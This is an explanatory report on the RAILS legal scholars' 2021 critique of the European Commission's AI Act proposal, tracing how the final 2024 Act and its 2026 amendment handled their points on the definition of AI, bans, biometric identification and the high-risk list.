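# The RAILS legal scholars' 2021 critique of the EU AI Act proposal, and what the final law changed

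## What did the RAILS authors assess, and what was their verdict?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few uses of AI and sets conditions for others that could endanger people's safety or rights. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its proposal for the Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, took three years to amend and adopt it. In October 2021, five legal scholars from the Robotics and AI Law Society (RAILS), a German association, published a 15-page assessment of the proposal, *The European Commission’s Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*. They were Martin Ebers, Veronica Hoch, Frank Rosenkranz, Hannah Ruschemeier and Björn Steinrötter. They supported the law but objected to much of its text.

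### The society and the authors

RAILS dates its founding to August 2017, and Ebers and Steinrötter were among its eight founders. Its *Statute* (2017) describes it as a non-profit society that pursues its aims "neutrally and independently" and whose tasks include sending statements to legislative bodies. The statute also lets companies join, for fees of up to €4,000 a year, and provides for an advisory board on which AI and robotics firms can sit. The paper is friendly to industry on some points. For instance, the authors wanted companies to have more than 15 days to report serious incidents. But they also asked for much heavier burdens, such as outside checks before certain systems go on sale. They declared no external funding and no conflict of interest.

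All five are lawyers, and four of them work mainly in private law, which governs dealings between individuals and companies.

- Ebers, the society's president, is professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia. CAIS's *Prof. Dr. Martin Ebers*, a profile from the Center for Advanced Internet Studies in Bochum, also lists German and European private and commercial law.
- Hoch, now Hoch-Loy, was at Ruhr University Bochum in 2021. The University of Bayreuth has since appointed her to a junior professorship in civil law, intellectual property law and digitalisation law.
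- Rosenkranz was junior professor for civil law in the digital age at Bochum, with contract and consumer law among the research fields in CAIS's *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Frank Rosenkranz*.
- Ruschemeier is the public lawyer of the group. She worked at CAIS in 2021 and now holds a chair at Osnabrück, according to IViR's *Hannah Ruschemeier*, a profile from an information-law institute that has her as a fellow.
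- Steinrötter teaches IT and media law at Potsdam. He describes his focus as civil, data and intellectual property law in a magazine portrait, the University of Potsdam's *Do We Want Artificial Intelligence to Administer Law?* (2020).

They submitted the paper to *J*, an MDPI journal, on 15 September 2021. The journal accepted a revised version 13 days later and published it on 8 October in a special issue on AI and law. The authors call it a position paper and a "preliminary assessment", meant as a basis for further discussion. Ruschemeier's list of publications, *Schriften- und Vortragsverzeichnis* (2023), includes a 2021 German article by the same five people on the same draft. Its subtitle translates roughly as "right direction, in need of optimisation", which is a fair summary of the English paper too.

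### How the proposal worked

The Commission sorted AI systems by the risk their use poses. *A proposal for the Regulation of AI offers the first structured approach* (2021), by the law firm Allen & Overy, counted three classes: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk. Most later accounts split the last class in two, because some low-risk systems are subject to transparency duties and the rest to none. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the final law, shows a pyramid of four levels.

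| Level | Example | Consequence under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Public authorities scoring citizens on their social behaviour | Ban |
| High risk | Software that ranks job applicants | Permission only if the system meets mandatory requirements |
| Limited risk | Chatbots and deepfakes | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI or with artificial content |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No new duties |

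A system could count as high-risk in two ways. It could be part of a product that EU safety law already covered, such as a machine or a medical device, or it could serve one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring. The RAILS authors call the second kind "stand-alone" systems.

For high-risk systems, the Commission borrowed its method from EU product-safety law, specifically the New Legislative Framework, the common set of rules for goods such as toys and machinery. Legislators write broad "essential requirements" into the law. European standards organisations, which are private bodies, work out the technical detail in harmonised standards, and a manufacturer who follows those standards is legally presumed to comply. The manufacturer confirms that the product conforms and attaches the CE mark. Public authorities mostly get involved once the product is on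 the market.

Under the proposal, a company that sold software for ranking job applicants was a *provider*. Before the first sale, it had to control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, explain the system's output to its customers and make human oversight possible. It then had to carry out a *conformity assessment* to check that the system met these requirements. Providers of hiring software did this alone. Only a few systems, chiefly certain biometric ones, needed a *notified body*, an independent organisation with an official mandate to test products. The company then attached the CE mark and entered the system in an EU database. After the sale, it had to monitor the system, report serious incidents and repeat the assessment if it modified the software substantially. A national *market surveillance authority* could demand data and documents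 from the company and order it to withdraw or recall the product.

The employer who bought the software was the *user* (*deployer* in the final Act) and had lighter duties. The job applicant had no role in the scheme. A new European AI Board, chaired by the Commission, could issue opinions but could not enforce anything.

Many of the authors' objections stem from this choice of model. Engineers can agree on how hot a toaster's casing may get, but whether hiring software treats people fairly depends on how fairness is defined, and the authors point out that some accepted definitions are incompatible. In their view, such questions call for political debate, and legislators should not leave them to standards bodies or the companies themselves.

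### What a legal reading can establish

The authors read the draft closely, almost article by article, from the EU's power to pass such a law to the subjects the Commission left out. They ask whether its terms are clear, whether a company could comply and which cases it doesn't cover. They don't survey companies, test systems or estimate costs.

Their first objection concerns the Act's legal basis. The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power to do so. For most of the Act, the Commission relied on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which permits laws that improve the internal market. In its 2000 *Tobacco Advertising* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that this article gives no general power to regulate markets. Ebers and colleagues therefore ask how a ban on social scoring by public authorities removes a barrier to trade. They also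 doubt that the Commission's other legal basis, Article 16, fits, because it concerns data protection and bans like this one mainly protect other rights and democratic values. The legal texts are enough to raise this problem, but it is much harder to judge whether a court would strike down the bans, and they say only that the legal basis is doubtful.

The paper's claims about the draft's effects are harder to check than its claims about the wording. A reader can compare the draft with the authors' statement that the Commission's definition of AI "covers almost every computer program". The authors also predict that the definition would lead to overregulation, though they hedge this with "potentially". Whether it would depends on how many simple programs companies sell for high-risk uses and on what compliance would cost them, and the paper has no figures for either. Where the authors appeal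 to experience, for example to the uneven enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they rely on other people's studies.

### Too much regulation and too little

The authors conclude that the proposal is "generally well designed" and that regulating by risk is the most practical approach available. Their main concerns are that the definition of AI is so broad it could lead to overregulation, and that enforcement relies so heavily on companies checking themselves that it could lead to underregulation.

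These complaints are compatible because the definition determines which products fall under the law, while the enforcement rules determine what happens to those products. For example, one program for screening job applicants might apply a handful of fixed rules, such as rejecting anyone without a driving licence. Another might have learned from ten years of past hiring decisions, and nobody can say exactly why it prefers one candidate to another. The mandatory requirements respond to problems of the learning program, which the authors identify as opacity, complexity, dependence on data and autonomous behaviour. The makers of both programs would have had to meet the same requirements, which is arguably excessive for the fixed rules. Both would also have certified their own work, which is arguably too lenient for the learning program.

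The faults can also make each other worse. The authors list whether software is an AI system at all among the matters that the Commission left to the provider's judgement. A cautious company would read the broad and unclear definition as covering its software and bear the cost of complying, while a careless one could decide that the law did not apply to it. Since no outsider had to check the product before it went on sale, that mistake might go unnoticed for a long time.

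The charge of overregulation is overstated, because the draft attached duties only to particular uses of AI, not to every program that met its definition. The authors' worry therefore applies to simple software in sensitive settings, a far smaller group than "almost every computer program" suggests. They also concede that a broad definition makes sense for the bans, since it matters little to a citizen whether machine learning or fixed rules produced a social score.

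### Other critics in 2021

Several of these points were already in print by October. On 18 June the EU-level privacy authorities, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, issued their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). Like the RAILS authors, they welcomed the risk-based approach, criticized the lack of rights for affected individuals and wanted the ban on social scoring to cover private companies. They wanted outside checks for every high-risk system, while the RAILS authors asked the Commission to explore them for "at least certain" ones. In August Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues from the LEADS Lab, a law and technology group at the University of Birmingham, published *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (2021). They objected to the discretion given to providers, the missing complaints mechanism and the lack of democratic input into technical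 standards. Ebers and colleagues cite both documents and disagree with the privacy authorities on one point of data protection law. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), by the AI researcher Patrick Glauner, grew out of evidence to German and French parliamentary committees in May. Glauner also criticized the definition of AI, noting that it would cover a program that computes an average, but concluded that existing law made the Act unnecessary, except possibly for a few novel uses. Glauner's examples of adequate law come from healthcare, aviation and nuclear power, but hiring software has no comparable safety regime. The RAILS authors treated the broad definition as a drafting fault and still thought the law was worth having.

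So much agreement makes it hard to credit any later change to one paper. In June, for example, EDPB-EDPS criticised the high-risk list for leaving out AI that sets insurance premiums. In October the RAILS authors named the same gap, citing a commentary that the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt had published in July. A legislator who wanted to add insurance to the list could have found the idea in any of the three documents or thought of it independently. Where the final law matches a RAILS criticism, legislators changed the text in the direction the authors wanted, but the match is not evidence that they had read the paper.

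### From the proposal to the present law

The authors were commenting on a first draft. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023, and the two reached a deal on 9 December 2023. They signed the final Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2024), on 13 June 2024. Two years later they amended it through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which, among other changes, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending act is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. The European Parliament briefing gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but this report uses the date on the act itself because the Parliament did not adopt its position until 16 June.

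Three labels describe how each criticism fared in these legal texts. A criticism is *met* if legislators removed the fault, *partly met* if they removed some of it and *not met* if they left it in place. A criticism can be met even if legislators didn't use the authors' preferred solution. The labels don't show whether a criticism was justified, since legislators sometimes give in to a weak objection and ignore a strong one.

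## Did the proposal define AI too broadly, and whom did it cover?

Article 3(1) of the proposal defined an AI system as software that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, and that was developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I. The annex covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, and statistical approaches together with search and optimisation methods. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft described this as a single, future-proof definition.

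Neither condition excluded much, since nearly all software produces outputs that influence something and programmers use logic and statistics everywhere. Portugal made similar comments in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a November working paper. It called the definition "absurdly vague" and circular, because Annex I was supposed to identify AI techniques, but the draft treated anything that used the techniques in Annex I as AI.

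### Do simple programs need the high-risk rules?

Ebers and colleagues accept a wide definition of AI for the bans but not for the high-risk requirements, which address problems typical of machine learning. Their argument implies that one definition cannot suit both parts of the law, but they neither draft a replacement nor propose separate definitions.

This argument is weak because it assumes that simple programs need less control. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme is a counterexample. The government's software spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly across fortnights, compared the result with what they had reported and treated the difference as grounds for a debt. The software did not learn from data. Its method was wrong for many people with irregular earnings, and it produced unlawful debts for hundreds of thousands of them before the government abandoned it in 2019. Several of the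 proposed high-risk requirements, including testing before release, technical documentation and human oversight, would have helped guard against such an error. Portugal criticized the definition, but it also wanted transparency rules for automated decisions on credit, social benefits and insurance.

The RAILS authors do not mention that the draft also made some allowance for simple programs. Its strictest data rules, including the demand for error-free data sets, applied only to systems that train models with data. Under Article 10(6), other high-risk systems needed only appropriate data governance practices. The authors' argument is therefore strongest on training data, where the Commission had already partly accepted it, and weaker on documentation, testing and oversight. They were right that the definition was too wide to guide anyone, but it doesn't follow that programs using hand-written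 rules are safe enough to leave out of the law.

### Where the final Act draws the line

Legislators eventually dropped Annex I's list of techniques. The Council of the EU's first compromise draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), appeared seven weeks after the RAILS paper and kept the annex. It also required a system to work out how to reach its objectives by learning, reasoning or modelling, with the stated aim of excluding traditional software. The final Article 3(1) covers a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. The system may adapt after deployment but need not. The 2026 amendment did not change this wording, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law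 firm Osborne Clarke.

Most software runs on a machine and has some autonomy, so whether it counts as AI depends almost entirely on the word "infers". *Recital 12*, in the Act's preamble, explains the word. It excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", but includes machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches that infer from encoded knowledge. The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of knowledge-based approaches, because people write all the rules in a classic expert system.

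The European Commission tried to clarify the definition in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, first issued in February 2025 and reissued in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

Suppose a benefits office uses two programs. One calculates a claimant's entitlement from income, rent and household size, using thresholds that officials copied from the statute. The other is a classifier trained on thousands of past cases to predict whether a new claimant is eligible. Annex III lists deciding who qualifies for public benefits as a high-risk use. Under the proposal, both programs would probably have been high-risk AI systems, the classifier as machine learning and the calculator as a logic-based program.

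The final Act still covers the classifier. The Commission's examples of AI include fraud detection systems trained on labelled transactions, which work the same way. The Act no longer covers the calculator, because it does only "basic data processing", the Commission's term for programs that apply fixed human-written rules without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage.

| Program in the benefits office | Proposal | Final Act, on the Commission's reading |
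|---|---|---|
| Calculator with fixed rules written by officials | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Expert system that draws conclusions from encoded rules | Covered | Covered |
| Classifier trained on past cases | Covered | Covered |
| Forecast of next month's claims from the average of past months | Probably covered | Not covered |

The calculator and the expert system are hard to tell apart because people write the rules for both. If officials keep adding rules to the calculator, and it starts combining them to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down, at some point it begins to infer. The European Commission gives no test for when this happens, and its examples conflict. It calls early expert systems for medical diagnosis a prominent example of AI, but later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". It counts search methods as AI techniques but excludes a chess program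 that searches through possible moves. A legal blog post, Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), found no obvious logic behind the examples and said the guidelines had magnified the contradiction in recital 12.

Simple statistical methods raise a similar problem. The Commission excludes programs whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, even if they use machine learning. It also excludes software that calculates a population average from a survey, which answers Glauner's complaint that the draft would cover a program for computing averages. But the guidelines mention linear and logistic regression in an unclear sentence about optimisation methods, and they treat long-established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. Banks have used logistic regression to score borrowers for decades, so a bank could argue that its scoring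 model is not AI, even though the model was trained on data about past borrowers and credit scoring is a listed high-risk use.

Legislators therefore partly met the criticism of the definition, removing most of the excess breadth but leaving much of the uncertainty. Because they kept a single definition for the whole Act, the narrower wording also limits the bans. An authority that computes social scores from a hand-written points table now appears to fall outside the ban on social scoring, although the RAILS scholars had argued that the bans should apply regardless of technique.

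### Research, exports and the supply chain

The proposal had no exception for research, so an academic who worked with a company and then published a model might have counted as a provider. The final Act meets this criticism by exempting systems and models that serve only scientific research and development (Article 2(6)). It also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions (Article 2(8)).

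The final law partly meets the RAILS scholars' criticism by exempting free and open-source systems. Under Article 2(12), the exemption does not apply to systems that are high-risk, fall under a ban or carry transparency duties. Volunteers who put free hiring software into service could therefore still have to carry out a conformity assessment, the burden that worried the scholars. The systems that are exempt would have had almost no duties even without the exemption.

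The proposal applied to "users of AI systems located within the Union", which could refer to the location of the users or of the systems. Ebers and colleagues wanted it to mean the users, because a system in the cloud has no obvious location and a company could easily move it abroad. The final Article 2(1) resolves this ambiguity as they wanted, by covering deployers that "have their place of establishment or are located within the Union". Only a person or an organisation can have a place of establishment, so the phrase must refer to the deployers rather than their systems.

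The final Act still does not stop a European company from building a system that is banned in the EU and selling it only to a foreign government. The ban on manipulative systems applies to placing a system on the market, which the Act defines as supplying it on the Union market. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, were therefore wrong to assume that the ban would prevent sales to oppressive regimes. The RAILS authors recognised that the proposal did not cover such exports and saw serious ethical concerns for people abroad. They accepted the gap and did not ask for a change, because a law based on the internal market can hardly govern products that never enter it.

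The authors also asked whether each component of a system, such as a pre-trained model from another manufacturer, had to comply separately. The final Act resolves this criticism by applying the duties to the high-risk system as a whole and making its provider responsible for them. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

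The authors asked whether a customer who buys AI as a service is a provider or a user. The final law partly meets their criticism. A customer who rents a finished system is normally a deployer. Under Article 25, the customer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one or turns another system to a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then supply the necessary information, unless it has clearly ruled out such a change. If it has ruled one out, the customer takes on a provider's duties without the knowledge needed to fulfil them, as the authors feared.

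The draft's term "user" was confusing because it could suggest the person chatting with a bot, whom the draft called a "natural person". In a hospital, it could mean the institution, a doctor or a nurse. The final Act partly meets this criticism by using "deployer" instead and referring separately to "affected persons". However, the definition still depends on who uses the system "under its authority", and the Act has no rule for organisations that share control.

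### Who is responsible for general-use AI?

Ebers and colleagues gave one paragraph to "general-use AI systems", which can serve many purposes. The proposal assumed that whoever developed a system also decided what it was for. If another company built a general text system into hiring software, the original developer might face duties for a use it had little influence over. The authors asked the Commission to clarify the responsibilities but did not suggest how.

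Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius illustrated the problem with GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. The proposal required providers of chatbots to ensure that people knew they were dealing with a machine. They asked whether OpenAI would have to make every output end in "#bot" if a customer used GPT-3 to write posts for Twitter. That would make little sense for a system that could just as easily write a news article. They suggested dropping the distinction between provider and user. Under the Council of the EU's November 2021 draft, by contrast, supplying a general-purpose system would have triggered none of the Act's requirements, leaving the burden on companies further down the supply chain.

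The final Act divides the responsibility. It distinguishes a general-purpose AI *model*, which can perform many distinct tasks, from the systems that contain it. Chapter V, which has applied since August 2025, requires the model's provider to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
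- publish a summary of the training content

Free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

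In the hiring example, one company trains a language model, a software firm builds it into a program that ranks applicants, and an employer buys the program. The model's developer must give the software firm documentation. The software firm is the provider of a high-risk system and must meet all the requirements, including the conformity assessment. The employer is the deployer. If the employer instead sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants, it changes the chatbot's purpose and may itself become the provider.

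The final text meets this criticism by allocating the main duties. The software firm is still responsible for a model it did not train and may not be able to inspect, and the model's developer may protect its trade secrets when preparing the documentation. Chapter V also goes well beyond the paper's request, because the systemic-risk duties apply even if nobody builds the model into a high-risk product.

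### What may member states add, and did the EU have the power to legislate?

The definition also affects national law, because the more an EU law harmonises, the less freedom member states have to make their own rules. The RAILS authors asked whether the proposal set a minimum that states could exceed or a uniform standard that they could not. The answer would affect, for example, whether a state could ban social scoring by private companies.

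In a fuller argument, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that Article 1 of the proposal promised harmonised rules for AI systems in general, not just high-risk ones. They argued that the Act would therefore have covered most software while imposing duties on only a small part of it. Member states could have lost the power to regulate the rest, even though the EU would have set no rules of its own for it. For example, a country that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems sold there would have needed the Commission's approval under a narrow exception.

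It was less certain whether member states could still set their own rules on the *use* of AI. In a 2016 case involving Philip Morris, the Court of Justice left states free to regulate some features of tobacco packaging, but the court relied on a directive that expressly harmonised only "certain aspects". The AI proposal had no such wording. The two scholars doubted whether France could keep its transparency rules for public-sector algorithms, and they warned that the Act might deregulate more than it regulated.

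The narrower final definition eases this problem, because the Act no longer limits what states may do about software such as the hand-written benefits calculator. For AI systems, Recital 1, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024), still rules out national restrictions "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation", as the proposal did. Legislators added explicit permission for states to protect workers better when employers use AI (Article 2(11)) and to pass stricter laws on the use of remote biometric identification (Article 5(5)). The final ban on social scoring also covers companies, which resolves the question about private scoring. But the doubts raised in 2021 about a national transparency rule for low-risk systems remain, so the final law partly meets this criticism.

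The objection to the EU's power to legislate remains unanswered. The European Commission argued in the memorandum that some member states were already considering their own AI rules, which would fragment the market. This reasonably justifies using Article 114 for the high-risk requirements, because a company selling hiring software could otherwise face different rules in every country. The case is weaker for banning social scoring by public authorities, though the ban also covers sales of the software, and differing national bans would affect that trade.

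The Commission relied on Article 16, the data protection article, to regulate police use of biometric identification. Comparing faces with a database involves personal data, so the RAILS scholars' objection to Article 16 is less persuasive here than for social scoring. Their objection to the detailed conditions is stronger, because conditions such as prior authorisation by a judge or independent authority usually belong to national police law or criminal procedure.

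The final Act rests on the same two treaty articles. Recital 3 now also relies on Article 16 for certain other police uses of AI, but it does not separately justify the ban on social scoring. A national court could still ask the Court of Justice whether that ban is valid.

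## Did the risk categories catch the right systems?

Article 5 of the proposal banned four practices: manipulating people with subliminal techniques, exploiting the vulnerabilities of particular groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live facial recognition by the police in public places. Ebers and colleagues agreed that some uses of AI deserve a ban but saw "many loopholes" in these four. The final Act rewrote all four bans and added four more, and the 2026 amendment added another two.

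| Practice | Proposal of 2021 | Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Ban on subliminal techniques likely to cause physical or psychological harm | Ban on subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm |
| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities and those acting for them | Ban for everyone |
| Live facial recognition in public places | Ban for the police, with three exceptions | Ban for the police, with three redrafted exceptions |
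| Emotion recognition | No ban | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by their biometric data | No ban | Ban on inferring race, religion, sexual orientation and certain other traits |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | No ban | Ban if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building facial recognition databases | No ban | Ban on untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV |
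| Generating intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No ban | Ban since 2 December 2026 |

### Manipulation and social scoring

The RAILS scholars complained that the draft defined neither "subliminal technique" nor "materially distorting" a person's behaviour, although many ordinary app features steer people without their noticing. They also read the ban as covering only systems meant to harm, most of which criminal law probably forbids anyway. That reading is too narrow, because the system had to be meant to distort behaviour but the harm only had to be likely, as the scholars acknowledge later in the paper.

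The final wording of the ban, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, and it covers harm to groups. A distortion is material if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they would not otherwise have made. Article 3 now defines 70 terms, but "subliminal" is still not one of them. The omission matters less than in 2021 because the ban now also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques.

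A gambling app might learn when a user is most likely to chase losses and send an offer at that moment. The draft would have counted the loss of the user's savings only if it came with physical or psychological harm. Under the final Act, a financial loss can be "significant harm". An app that tricks a million customers out of five euros each is a harder case, because no single customer loses much and the article does not specify whether small losses are counted together. The authors had asked the Commission to consider such "collective harms", which individuals can rarely prove or remedy in private lawsuits.

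The RAILS scholars also noticed that a manipulative system that did not meet the ban's harm condition would not automatically be high-risk, so it might face no rules. This is still true, except that Annex III now lists systems intended to influence elections and referendums as high-risk. Legislators partly addressed the criticism of the manipulation ban.

On social scoring, the scholars' main objection was that the ban covered only public authorities, although a private score can also shut people out of credit or a home. The final Act removes that limit, so their question about when a company acts on an authority's behalf no longer matters. Two of their doubts remain. The ban still applies only to scores "leading to" unfavourable treatment, so an organisation can argue that an employee made the decision and the score was only one factor. And where the treatment occurs in the same context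 as the scored behaviour, the ban applies only if the treatment is unjustified or "disproportionate", which is hard to judge in advance. Some vagueness is probably unavoidable, because without such a test the ban might stop an online marketplace from suspending a seller for repeated fraud.

### Biometric systems

The RAILS scholars wanted a general ban on biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. It would have covered companies as well as the police, recorded footage as well as live video, and identification by traits such as movement as well as by face. They argued that people who merely expect to be identified may hesitate to exercise their rights, for example by attending a demonstration.

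The final Act falls well short of this. It bans only live identification by the police, with exceptions for finding missing persons and victims of certain crimes, preventing attacks, and looking for suspects. If the police run recorded CCTV footage through the same software, it counts as a high-risk system, which the Act permits under conditions.

The authors were most concerned about the exception for suspects. The draft allowed it for offences on the European arrest warrant list with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and they expected ordinary police work to meet that condition regularly. The final Act raises the threshold to four years and replaces the warrant list with its own, in Annex II. The extra year makes little difference, because the threshold still depends on the maximum sentence rather than the one a suspect is likely to receive.

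The new safeguards probably do more. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and, except in an emergency, register the system. As in the draft, they need authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must now apply within 24 hours. They can use the system only if their member state has passed a law permitting it.

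The RAILS scholars thought a ban on private use even more important, because companies pursue commercial interests and are not bound to serve the common good. Their argument leaves out the GDPR, whose Article 9 already forbids companies to process biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The AI Act leaves that rule in place. A supermarket therefore cannot freely identify every shopper, even though Article 5 of the AI Act does not mention supermarkets. The Act's new ban on scraping facial images also applies to companies.

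The draft did not ban systems that infer emotions or sort people by their bodily features. The authors wanted a ban on sorting people by any ground on which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination. The final Act bans this for some grounds, including race, religion and sexual orientation, but not for sex, age or disability. A shop can still use cameras that classify customers by sex and age. It can also try to read their moods, because the ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools.

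The RAILS scholars' demand for a wider ban on police use of identification systems is hard to reconcile with their doubts about the EU's power to regulate police procedure. The conflict does not arise for companies, because banning the sale or use of a product is ordinary market regulation. But the ban on live identification, unlike the other bans in the original proposal, covers only the use of a system and not its sale, so it governs police conduct more than trade. Extending it would have made this problem worse, and the scholars do not address this.

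### Who may add a ban?

Some harms become visible only once people use a system, so the authors considered letting the Commission add to the list of bans on its own. They decided this would go too far, given how much a total ban restricts. In line with this view, the final Act requires the Commission to review the list regularly but lets only the Parliament and the Council change it.

In 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act to add rules on systems that generate nude images of real people or child sexual abuse material. The amending act's recitals cite the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into nude images. A provider breaks the new rules if it intends its system to produce either kind of material. It also breaks them if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification and the provider has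 no reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to produce such material. An image generator with effective filters therefore remains lawful even if a determined user gets round them, but its provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

The authors noted that the draft required only disclosure for deepfakes, although these can ruin reputations and spread false news. The 2026 bans deal with a small part of that problem, because a fake video of a politician taking a bribe still needs only a label. The two bans became law less than two years after the Act entered into force, which supports the authors' view that the Commission did not need the power. But sexual abuse imagery is an easy case, and lawmakers might take much longer to agree on, say, emotion recognition in shops.

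### Uses missing from the high-risk list

The RAILS scholars noted that the proposal's Annex III omitted housing, the setting of insurance premiums, and health applications outside medical-device law. *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, shows that legislators filled some of these gaps.

- **Insurance:** The list now includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. It does not include car or home insurance, or software that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid.
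- **Health:** It covers decisions on access to public healthcare and the ranking of patients in emergency departments, but not appointment scheduling or estimates of how long a patient will need a bed.
- **Housing:** It has no entry of its own. Some housing software is high-risk by other routes.

The criticism of these omissions is therefore partly met.

The authors also wanted the list to cover place-based predictive policing. The draft's entries on crime prediction concerned individuals, so a program that forecasts which streets will see burglaries fell outside them. Police record more offences where they patrol more, so a model trained on those records may keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. The authors warned of over-policing and systemic discrimination.

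Legislators tightened the rules on predicting who will offend but did not extend them to predicting where crime will happen. They banned predictions that a particular person will offend if these rest solely on profiling or personality traits, which is stricter than anything the RAILS scholars had proposed for policing software. The policing entries in Annex III cover assessments of potential victims, polygraphs, the reliability of evidence, the risk of offending by particular people, and profiling. A map of expected burglaries fits none of them unless it draws on profiles of individuals, so the final law does not resolve this criticism.

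Under the proposal, the Commission could add new uses to Annex III, but only within the areas already listed, such as employment or law enforcement. The RAILS scholars wanted it to be able to add whole areas. The final Article 7 keeps the restriction. The Commission can add or modify a use if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed, and remove one that no longer poses a significant risk. For new areas, the 2024 text of Article 112 only requires the Commission to report every four years, starting in 2028, on whether legislators should add them.

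The final law doesn't meet this criticism either, but the restriction matters less than the authors suggest, because most of their own examples fit existing areas. The Commission could add place-based policing under law enforcement, and car insurance or private housing under essential services. It already has the power to do this, but it needs evidence of sufficient risk and the will to act. The authors also asked for transparent criteria and public participation when the Commission revises the list. Article 7 lists eleven criteria, including how far people depend on the outcome and how reversible it is, but gives the public no right to take part.

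### An example: scoring tenants

Suppose a company sells private landlords software, trained on past tenants' records, that ranks applicants for a flat. The best guide to whether this software is high-risk under the Act is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It had not appeared by early December. Even the final version will not bind the courts.

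Software that predicts whether an applicant will pay the rent is probably high-risk. The draft defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to meet payment obligations, and it treats a credit score that decides access to housing as a listed use. Credit scoring was already on the 2021 proposal's high-risk list, so the RAILS scholars somewhat overstated the gap for housing.

If the software instead uses references from earlier landlords to predict whether the applicant will be noisy or damage the flat, it is probably not high-risk. Such software does not assess ability to pay, and the entry on public benefits, which covers social housing, applies only to public authorities and those acting for them. Yet a rejected applicant is refused a home whether the software predicted nuisance or unpaid rent.

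If the software bases its prediction on years of social media posts, it may be illegal. It then evaluates people on their social behaviour, and the landlord treats them worse in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. This is one of the two forms of social scoring that the Act bans. Changing the data source can thus move a product straight from almost no duties to a complete ban, which supports the authors' complaint that the categories are too coarse.

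A landlord might also ask a general chatbot to rank the applicants. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), organisations regularly ask whether such tools are high-risk simply because customers could use them for a listed purpose. The European Commission would look at how the provider presents the product. A tool can count as high-risk if the provider markets it for every purpose and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

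### Can providers opt out of the high-risk class?

The authors wanted a more detailed classification of risk, partly because companies had to assess their own products. Legislators responded to the breadth of Annex III with an exemption that was not in the proposal. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
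- improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make

The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system and show the documentation to an authority on request. A system can never qualify if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their reliability or economic situation. The tenant software that predicts rent payments therefore remains high-risk, even if the landlord makes the final choice.

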